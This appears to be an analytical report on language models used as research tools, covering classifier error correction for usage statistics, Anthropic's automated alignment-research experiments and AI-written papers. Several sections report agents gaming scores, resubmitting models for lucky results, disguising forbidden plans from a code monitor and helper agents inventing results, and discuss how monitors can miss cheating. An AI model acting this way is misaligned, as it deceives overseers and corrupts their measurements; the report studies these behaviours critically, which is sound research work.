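For OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues also used language models to classify messages so that researchers would not have to read them. They compared the classifiers with human judgement on a public collection of chatbot conversations. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages on personal ChatGPT accounts were unrelated to work, and only about 4% concerned programming. Computing tasks have made up roughly a third of conversations with Claude. Much of this difference is probably real, since Claude is popular with programmers, but the companies use different categories, and OpenAI counted messages while Anthropic counted conversations. Neither company's figures represent AI use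 in general.

### How a classifier's mistakes change a percentage

A classifier can be right most of the time and still give a misleading total. Two rates determine the result. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier catches, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves out. If the true share is p, then:

observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

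The first part is the true cases the classifier catches, and the second is the false alarms. Suppose 20% of conversations are really coursework, and the classifier has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Out of 1,000 conversations, 200 are coursework, and the classifier catches 170 of them. It also mislabels 80 of the other 800 as coursework, perhaps because a parent asking about photosynthesis sounds like a pupil. That makes 250 in total, so the published figure would be 25%.

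Now suppose the company introduces a better classifier with a specificity of 95%. False alarms fall from 80 to 40, and the published figure falls to 21%. A reader comparing the two reports would conclude that students had lost interest in AI, although their behaviour had not changed.

The errors also distort measurements of change. With the first classifier, a true rise in coursework from 20% to 30% would appear as a rise from 25% to 32.5%, a quarter smaller than it was. The distortion is worst for rare categories. A use that accounts for 1% of conversations would appear to account for nearly 11%, and more than nine in ten of the conversations assigned to that category would not belong there.

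Researchers who know both error rates can reverse the calculation:

p = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first classifier, this gives (0.25 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.15 ÷ 0.75, which is 20%. For the second, it gives 0.16 ÷ 0.80, also 20%. Epidemiologists use the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. The correction's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the error rates used. If researchers believed that the first classifier's specificity was 92% rather than 90%, they would arrive at 22%.

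For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, published in September 2025, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) switched from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to the newer Sonnet 4 to label conversations from August 2025. Sonnet 4 classed 49% of them as automation, which exceeded augmentation for the first time. When the researchers labelled the same data with Sonnet 3.7, automation came to 45%. They still found a significant rise in directive use, so the trend appeared with both models, though its size differed.

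A larger sample would not have helped. With a million conversations, the margin of error from random sampling is about a tenth of a percentage point, and switching between two versions of Claude made a difference about forty times as large.

For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic changed classifiers again, to Sonnet 4.5. Automation fell by 4 points, to 45%, and augmentation was again more common. Appel and colleagues suggest that new product features may have encouraged people to collaborate more with Claude. In a note, they mention the new classifier and write that such effects "tend to be modest". But the previous switch had an effect as large as this drop, so it would be worth running Sonnet 4 on the November conversations before looking for an explanation in people's behaviour.

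### When the choice of model changes the conclusion

Researchers in other fields have begun to measure how often this kind of problem leads to wrong conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science research. A typical task was to label the economic positions in party manifestos to test whether Conservative manifestos were further to the right than Labour ones. They had 18 language models label the texts with various prompts, producing 13 million labels, and used these to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted an error when a model's labels led to a different conclusion from the reference labels.

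The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models did so for half. The error rate varied by task, from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models classifying ideology or the framing of an issue. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. Errors were most common, at nearly 70%, when a result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

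Baumann and colleagues named LLM hacking after p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one produces a significant result. Most LLM hacking is accidental, but dishonest researchers could do it on purpose. By choosing among the models and prompts in the study, they could have found a "significant" effect for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed, and reversed the direction of 68% of the real effects. Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in risk overall, but someone looking for a particular answer needs only one combination of model and prompt that gives it.

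These error rates do not transfer directly to the Economic Index, because most of its figures are simple shares rather than hypothesis tests, and Anthropic's current models are more capable than the ones Baumann and colleagues used. Their results on which tasks are risky are more worrying, because deciding whether a user is collaborating or delegating seems closer to classifying the framing of an issue than to spotting a joke. Agreement between people on how to classify conversations is not very reassuring either, because Baumann and colleagues found no link between how well people agreed on a task and how safe it was to leave to a model.

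Researchers often skip the checks. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on labelling with language models, and 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions. More than half of those 85 did not address validation.

### Correcting the labels with a human sample

Human labels are expensive, but a researcher doesn't need many to estimate how far off a model is. In prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model labels everything, people label a small random sample, and the researcher uses the difference between the two to correct the total. For a share or an average, the formula is:

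estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

Here f(x) is the model's label for a conversation and y is the human label, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first term is the average of the model's labels over all N conversations. The second is the average difference between the human and model labels in the n conversations that people checked.

The first coursework classifier labelled 25% of a million conversations as coursework. In this example, people check a random 1,000 of the million and find 200 coursework conversations, while the model labelled 250 of the same 1,000 as coursework. The average difference is −50 ÷ 1,000, or −5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 20%. Unlike the inverse formula, this method does not require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

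It also gives a valid margin of error. The standard error is roughly the square root of Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n, where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With a million model labels, the first term is close to zero, and the second gives a margin of about 2 percentage points either way. The 1,000 human labels alone would have given about 2.5 points. In this example, a million labels from a mediocre classifier narrow the margin about as much as 500 more human labels would.

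Baumann and colleagues tested two related correction methods and found the same limitation. The corrections brought false positives down to the rate researchers normally accept, but raised the false negative rate by up to 60 percentage points, because the wider margins made real effects harder to detect. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%. It was 30 to 40% when researchers combined human and model labels without correcting them, because with enough labels, even a slight bias can look like a real difference.

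All of these corrections require the conversations that humans check to be a fair sample of the rest, which is difficult when a company has promised not to read users' conversations. The transcripts that Anthropic's researchers checked came from people who chose to send feedback. Asking a random sample of users for permission would be better, although people with embarrassing conversations would be more likely to refuse.

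Anthropic could also ask users to label their own sessions. It already links survey answers to records of use, so it could ask people whether a recent session was for work, how long the task would have taken without Claude, and whether the result was any good. People would sometimes misremember, and those who answered might differ from those who didn't. But users would know whether the code ran the next day, which Claude cannot tell from the transcript.

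## Claude agents doing alignment research

In the interviews and the Economic Index, Claude collected or labelled data for studies that people had designed. In two experiments that Anthropic published in April and August 2026, Claude agents also came up with the ideas. People chose the problem and how to score the results. The agents decided what to try, wrote the code, trained the models and used the scores to choose their next step. Anthropic has released the code for both experiments, so other researchers can rerun them.

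### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without being able to tell reliably which answers are right. Researchers study a small version of this problem by using a weak language model in place of the human teacher and a strong one in place of the more capable system. In the main task of the April experiment, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The strong model learned from the weak model's labels, which were often wrong. Ideally, it would learn the general pattern from the correct labels and outperform the weak model, but at worst it would copy the mistakes.

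The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (trained − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's score, "trained" is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after learning from the correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the right reply 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. If the strong model reaches 75% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75. A strong model that scores lower than its teacher gets a negative PGR.

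In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher and the student were both small, openly available Qwen models, and the student was about eight times the size of the teacher. Each agent had its own workspace, from which the researchers had removed the correct labels. The agents shared a forum and a code store, and a server returned the PGR of any predictions they submitted.

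Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour. In the example above, a PGR of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas intuitive, but a few surprised them. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, compared the teacher's label for each training example with the labels of examples that the strong model represented internally as similar. A label that differed from most of the others was more likely to be a mistake. The method combined this signal with three others and trained the strong model on only the best-scoring half of the examples.

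Besides choosing the problem, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas, and their final PGR was a little under three times that of the human researchers. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps did harm, because the agents could no longer run a small test of an idea before committing to a long training run.

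The comparison overstates the agents' advantage over the two researchers. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit predictions without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between versions of a method.

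The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' best methods on new tasks, judging answers to maths problems and computer code. They let themselves adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the human result. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor for code. The agents had clearly found something that worked beyond the chat data, but the 0.97 overstates how well it works in general.

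### Gaming the score, and a trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Some agents found ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance and kept the one that scored highest, and others worked out some of the correct labels from how the server's scores changed. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the task.

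Running a program is normally a good way to find out whether it works. It counted as reward hacking here because the experiment studied situations in which nobody has such a check. The score did not reflect this purpose, so an agent working only to raise the score had no reason to avoid running the program.

The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. In maths and coding, testing on harder problems of the same type didn't expose the shortcuts, because they worked on those problems too. Wen and colleagues conclude that researchers should test agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

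Anthropic also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own training systems. The score rose by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The announcement calls the method the agents' "most effective method", but the technical report calls it one of the best, with a PGR of 0.78. At least one other method in the report scored above 0.9, so the trial shows less about the agents' best work than the announcement implies.

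The method corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the strong model's own preferences. On Anthropic's data, those preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues asked the model only for a one-letter choice between two replies. They suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better, but they did not test this. For now, the experiment shows that agents can make rapid progress on a small, well-defined version of an alignment problem. It provides no evidence that the results improve a commercial model.

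### Ten alignment failures

The August experiment was about problems that existing models have. Anthropic had tried something similar in March with *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an agent that takes one example of bad behaviour, writes many related prompts and trains the model to handle them properly. It lowered one model's score on an existing sycophancy benchmark from 68% to 42% (lower is better). But A3 used a fixed style of training, and it wrote many of its own test questions along with the training questions.

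Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, picked ten alignment failures and, for each, a small open model with plenty of room to improve. They relied mainly on public benchmarks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time, and chose the training method.

A run began with a literature survey. Four agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for earlier work and wrote up each method they found as a short recipe. Five Opus 4.8 agents then worked in parallel, each going through the same loop:

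1. The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, searches the web and picks a method to try.
2. It writes a mini-paper that explains the method, the data and why the method should work. The system freezes the mini-paper before training starts, so the agent can't make up a different explanation once it knows the result.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark questions or training data from Claude or another larger model. A further monitor checks that the mini-paper describes the code accurately.
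4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI training.
5. A separate program evaluates the trained model and returns only the scores. The held-out test sits in an account that the agents can't open.
6. The result goes on a shared leaderboard, and the agent starts a new session with notes on what it has tried.

This continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

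In one mini-paper on sycophancy, the agent has the small model answer a question and then challenges the answer with "Are you sure?" It collects one reply in which the model stands by its answer and another in which it gives in, and trains the model to prefer the first. All the replies come from the small model. Without the ban on Claude's data, the agent could have written good answers for the small model to copy. That would have been a poor test of methods for aligning a model more capable than Claude, since no better model would be available to copy.

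### Why the score is a geometric mean

Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to work on. For each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 0.6 of the gap. The evaluator then took the geometric mean of these results, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gaps, the ordinary average is 0.63, but the geometric mean is 0.43. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't make up for that failure by doing well on the others.

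Improving a model's score on one benchmark is easy, and the improvement often doesn't carry over to others. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second. On a third, the model got worse, widening the gap by 12%. They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using a different benchmark for each of three teams, and again almost none of the improvement carried over.

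The percentages below come from the study's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The researchers later tried each fix on a larger model, and the last column gives that model's size relative to the original.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by best method | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
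| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.7× |
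| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

The results varied a great deal. The agents needed only 44 attempts to reach 96% on reward hacking, but reached just 26% on sycophancy after 221 attempts. These percentages don't show which failures are easiest to fix in general, because each row uses different benchmarks and the rows don't all use the same model.

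### Whether the fixes hold up elsewhere

On the held-out benchmarks, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Some of these tests were harder than others. The prompt injection test put the model in a new setting, in which it used tools as an agent. The power seeking test used new games from a benchmark the agents had already been working on, so passing it is weaker evidence that the fix is general.

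For each failure, the researchers then chose the leading method with the best held-out score and tested it with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another. The treated models were safer for almost every failure and conversation length. Petri was a more independent test than the held-out benchmarks because the researchers had not used it to choose the methods. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and judged the audits, so any idea of good behaviour that Claude models share could have influenced both the methods and the verdicts.

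The fixes also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals. The largest of these, with 14 billion parameters, was still far less capable than the leading commercial models.

For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Petri's scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method to 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, which a mid-leaderboard method reduced to 2.5 and the winner to 2.1. The mid-leaderboard methods therefore achieved most of the benefit. Chen and colleagues caution that they audited only four methods per failure, and suggest that the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they were capable of.

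Luck may also explain part of the winners' lead on the leaderboard. Each score contains some random error, and the highest of many scores tends to have a favourable error. Suppose 150 methods all really close 50% of the gap, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the 150 would then score about 60%. The agents' methods differed in quality, so luck can't explain the whole lead, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 scores is biased upwards. The percentages in the table all have this bias. The new tests avoid most of it because the researchers measured the chosen methods again.

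### What the fixes cost

Safety training can make a model worse at other things, so the evaluator also tested general knowledge, grade-school maths and precise instruction-following, and disqualified any method that caused a clear drop. The paper's appendix shows that instruction-following scores still fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The reward-hacking fix also lowered the model's maths score by 10 points. Anthropic's August announcement therefore overstated the results when it said that Claude had found fixes "without degrading capabilities".

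These methods passed because the tests were small. With 200 or 300 questions each, the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could have been chance, but all ten scores fell, which is unlikely to be chance. If the fixes made no difference and each score was as likely to rise as to fall, the probability of all ten falling would be 1 in 1,024. The real probability is higher, since several failures used the same model and all of them used the same questions, but the pattern still suggests that the fixes lowered scores.

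In a larger version of the experiment, twelve agents spent a week on each of two models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. They improved all ten in both models. On a scale where 100 would mean perfect behaviour on everything, the best acceptable version of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 22. Another version scored 48, but the evaluator rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Nearly all the rejected versions of this model failed for the same reason. Without this check, the evaluator would have chosen a model that looked safer but was less useful.

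### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the ten failures. The recruits contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers implemented every idea as described and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. For all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass.

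The humans had one attempt at each idea and never saw a score. They couldn't find out that a training setting was slightly too high, or that their score on one benchmark had not changed, which would make their overall score zero because it was a geometric mean. The agents had dozens of chances to correct such mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

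Anthropic's figures for deception make the difference between the agents and the human researchers look larger than it was. Its announcement says that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human researchers closed 20%. But the agents' figure is the average of the best method in each run, and the human figure is the average of all the human ideas. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, so the best human proposal closed roughly 60 to 70% of the gap. That is an impressive result given that the researcher could not test anything.

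The two methods were also very similar. Both used the model's own answers to train it to give the same answer under pressure as it did without pressure. The agent added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model had to learn to correct only the false statement. The human researcher focused on prompts where the model had given in. It would be fairer to compare the human ideas with the agents' first attempts, or to let the humans see their scores and try again.

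Cost is another argument for using agents, but the saving per project is smaller than the hourly rates suggest. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a human researcher cost $150. At those rates, five agents searching for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the cost of chips, while a single idea from a human would cost up to $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they start from a human idea. They began 30 new runs with one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In a smaller test on jailbreaks, they gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. The agents began with more varied methods, but the variety disappeared within about 20 attempts, and the final results were no better.

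This seems to conflict with the April experiment, in which different starting points helped a great deal. The difference may be due to the literature survey, which gave every agent in August published ideas before it started work. The agents certainly relied on published work, since 98% of their methods for sycophancy used versions of one known technique. The result therefore shows that one more idea from an experienced researcher added little to what the agents could already read. Because that reading was largely earlier human research, the result doesn't show that they could do without human ideas.

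### A weaker Claude training a stronger one

In most of the August study, a capable model improved much weaker ones. To help align their successors, however, AI systems will have to train models stronger than themselves. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The difference in ability was small. Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the early Opus 158 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

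Sonnet 5 could write training data but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, drawn from simple templates and public datasets.

In the main experiment, though, Petri was a separate test of finished methods. Here Sonnet 5 worked directly to improve the Petri score, and the 65% refers to that same score. It may therefore partly reflect the kind of overfitting that appeared when agents worked on a single benchmark, although a Petri audit covers more varied situations than most benchmarks do. An audit by a different tool, with a judge from another company, would show how much of the improvement is general.

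Anthropic's announcement and the paper also use different baselines for the efficiency of the training data. The announcement says the solution was about 15,000 times more efficient than Anthropic's production procedure. If that counts training examples, the production procedure would use more than 30 million. The paper compares the 2,400 examples with published training recipes for open models. Tülu 3 used about 300,000 pairs of answers, or 125 times as many, and Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons, nearly 600 times as many. Readers can check the paper's comparison against these recipes but would need Anthropic's internal figures to check the one in the announcement.

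Neither comparison is like for like. Commercial alignment training has to cover many situations beyond the ten failures, and the early Opus had already learned from some alignment data before Sonnet 5 started. The experiment shows that a small, well-chosen dataset can greatly improve a score on ten known failures, but not that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of the training.

### Cheating and the monitor

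After the April experiment, the researchers expected some agents to cheat. They had Claude models read the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a winning method.

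The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found. Sonnet 5 read the transcripts in pieces and flagged suspicious ones, which Opus 4.8 then reviewed in full. Opus 4.8 was also the researcher and the code monitor that approved the code before each training run. If it failed to recognise some kind of shortcut as cheating, it might use the shortcut as the researcher, approve it as the code monitor and clear it in the final review. Sonnet 5 is a different model, but its errors may be correlated with those of Opus 4.8.

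Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because such attempts still tend to show up in Opus 4.8's reasoning. This is a good reason to expect the monitor to catch deliberate cheating, but less reason to expect it to catch an agent that breaks a rule without realising it, since the reasoning would contain nothing suspicious. Researchers could measure how much the monitor misses by planting known cases of cheating in the transcripts. If the monitor caught half of them, for example, the best estimate of the real rate would be nearly 5%. Researchers could also have people or another company's model read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor had cleared.

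### Failures that already had benchmarks

The study's change of title reflects its most important limit. The first title claimed that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The later title drops that word and specifies "well-characterized" failures, which researchers have already defined and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues also wrote in an earlier version that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the later version, they say only that benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance decide it.

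The new wording is more accurate because people had already made many of the difficult judgements. They had decided what counts as sycophancy, written questions to detect it and chosen which benchmarks to trust. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers to check that it measured the right thing. Some of the benchmarks use a model judge, which can be as fallible as a person.

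An alignment failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so agents would have no score to improve. Rare failures are also hard to measure, because a test might need an enormous number of conversations to catch one. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, in which case researchers could not run 150 half-hour experiments to find a fix. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more concerned about hard-to-supervise tasks, on which agents could make mistakes that people don't detect.

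Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the fixes would survive further reinforcement learning, which companies often use to reward a model for completing tasks. They propose several ways to extend the method to failures without benchmarks, including a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Agents could then use the test to look for a fix.

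## AI systems running whole studies and writing the papers

In Anthropic's alignment experiments, every agent had to raise a score. Most research has no such score, so the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer, what evidence would settle the matter and when to abandon an approach. Several groups have let AI systems make these decisions in studies of AI, starting from a question or a brief and ending with a paper or a set of results. One such paper passed peer review at a workshop. Two others were rejected by the people who knew their subjects best.

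### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

The AI Scientist is a system that turns a research theme into a finished machine-learning paper. Researchers from the Japanese company Sakana AI, the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Oxford describe it in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), which *Nature* published in March.

The system runs on language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. One version extends code that people supply, and another writes its own from scratch. The system first proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and discards any ideas that are too similar to existing work.

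The more ambitious version organizes its experiments as a branching tree. At each branch, a model writes a plan and the code for it, runs the code and plots the results. If the code crashes, or a model that can read images finds problems in the plots, the system marks the attempt as faulty and may try to repair it. Otherwise it may develop the attempt further. The system first gets a basic version working and tunes its settings, then runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. After each stage, a model picks the most promising attempt as the starting point for the next stage.

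In one run, the system studied neural networks that take shortcuts, such as recognising a handwritten digit by its colour instead of its shape. It built a set of coloured digits to test whether slowing down part of the network's learning would help, and later added photographs of faces and birds. To write the paper, the system fills in a conference template from its notes and searches for papers to cite. The whole process takes from several to more than 15 hours.

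### Three papers at a workshop

Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. With the organisers' agreement, reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had planned before submitting it. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

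The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, three average submissions would have about a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and one acceptance out of three is below average. The workshop was also looking for interesting negative results, and the accepted paper reported one, so the system did not have to find a method that worked.

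People also chose which papers to submit. They picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop, the code ran and implemented the idea, and the formatting was correct. They did not edit the papers. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering, the system would have written the same three papers along with others, at greater cost. That is true, but to work out how often the system writes an acceptable paper, readers also need to know how many of its papers were not submitted.

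The team's researchers judged that one of the three papers met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. The system's common failings include underdeveloped ideas, code that implements them incorrectly, experimental errors and inaccurate citations. The workshop took place well over a year ago, so newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

### How accurate the Automated Reviewer is

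The system also reviews its own papers with an Automated Reviewer, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. The reviewer writes five reviews of a paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, then uses them to decide whether to accept the paper.

Lu and colleagues compared these decisions with ICLR's real ones, using papers from 2025 that could not have been in the model's training data. They took their human comparison from an experiment in which NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees.

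| Measure | Automated Reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected papers that it would accept | 52% | 17% |
| Accepted papers that it would reject | 17% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for accepted papers and one for rejected papers. The Automated Reviewer's rates are 83% for accepted papers and 48% for rejected ones. Human reviewers' rates are nearly the reverse, so the averages match even though the model is far more lenient.

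This leniency matters most when few of the papers are good. Suppose that 10 out of 100 AI-written papers deserve acceptance and that the error rates in the table apply to them. The Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 of the 10 good papers and 47 of the other 90, so about one in seven of the papers it accepted would be good. Human reviewers would accept about 5 of the good papers and 15 of the others, so about one in four of the papers they accepted would be good.

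Lu and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer has a higher F1 score than human reviewers, 0.67 against 0.49. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that are correct with the share of good papers it accepts. But ICLR had accepted 44% of the papers in this sample, so a reviewer that accepted every paper would score about 0.61. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the two conferences received different papers, which makes the comparison inexact.

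Lu and colleagues then used the Automated Reviewer to measure progress, and found that the AI Scientist's papers scored higher when it ran on newer models or had more computing power. The papers may well have improved, but newer models may also be better at producing writing that another language model rates highly. The researchers could check this by asking people to score a sample of papers from older and newer models without telling them which were which.

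*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system of agents that chose their own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop but judged them below the standard of a main conference. Nobody calibrated these ratings against human decisions, so they could be as lenient as the Automated Reviewer's.

### Agents working on unpublished questions

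A more demanding test is to give an agent a question that human researchers have just spent months on and have those researchers grade its answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call this a shadow evaluation. They used the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings.

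The first question was whether researchers can split a language model's persona, meaning its stable style and habits, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when changes in the data made the predictions less accurate, but not when the changes were harmless.

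Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, chips for experiments and access to the web. Each could also get reviews from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers gave no hints about promising approaches, but they fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were too hard to read.

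The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired failing machines and wrote code to reproduce every result. The researchers who wrote the original papers were impressed by the literature reviews and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. One agent found that training a model to imitate the style of misaligned answers did not make it broadly misaligned, which the reviewer considered a significant finding.

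Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Five times, a helper agent invented or misrepresented results, but the main agent caught it each time. The agents also dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted.

### Why the authors rejected both papers

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
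| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

In the personas paper, the agent picked five traits, including "formal" and "cheerful", without a principled reason. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with that trait. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, thought this might be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words whether or not its persona has changed in any deeper way. The agent conceded that, in a fair comparison, its method worked no better than an existing one.

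In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent offered an alternative alarm, but Nguyen found that it closely followed earlier work. The alarm also did much worse on real data than on artificial data.

Both agents gave up on their best ideas too early. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Each agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and moved to something safer when the test failed. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

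The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. For instance, it pointed out that the failure of six signals does not show that no signal can work. But it listed the serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer could recognise a good one.

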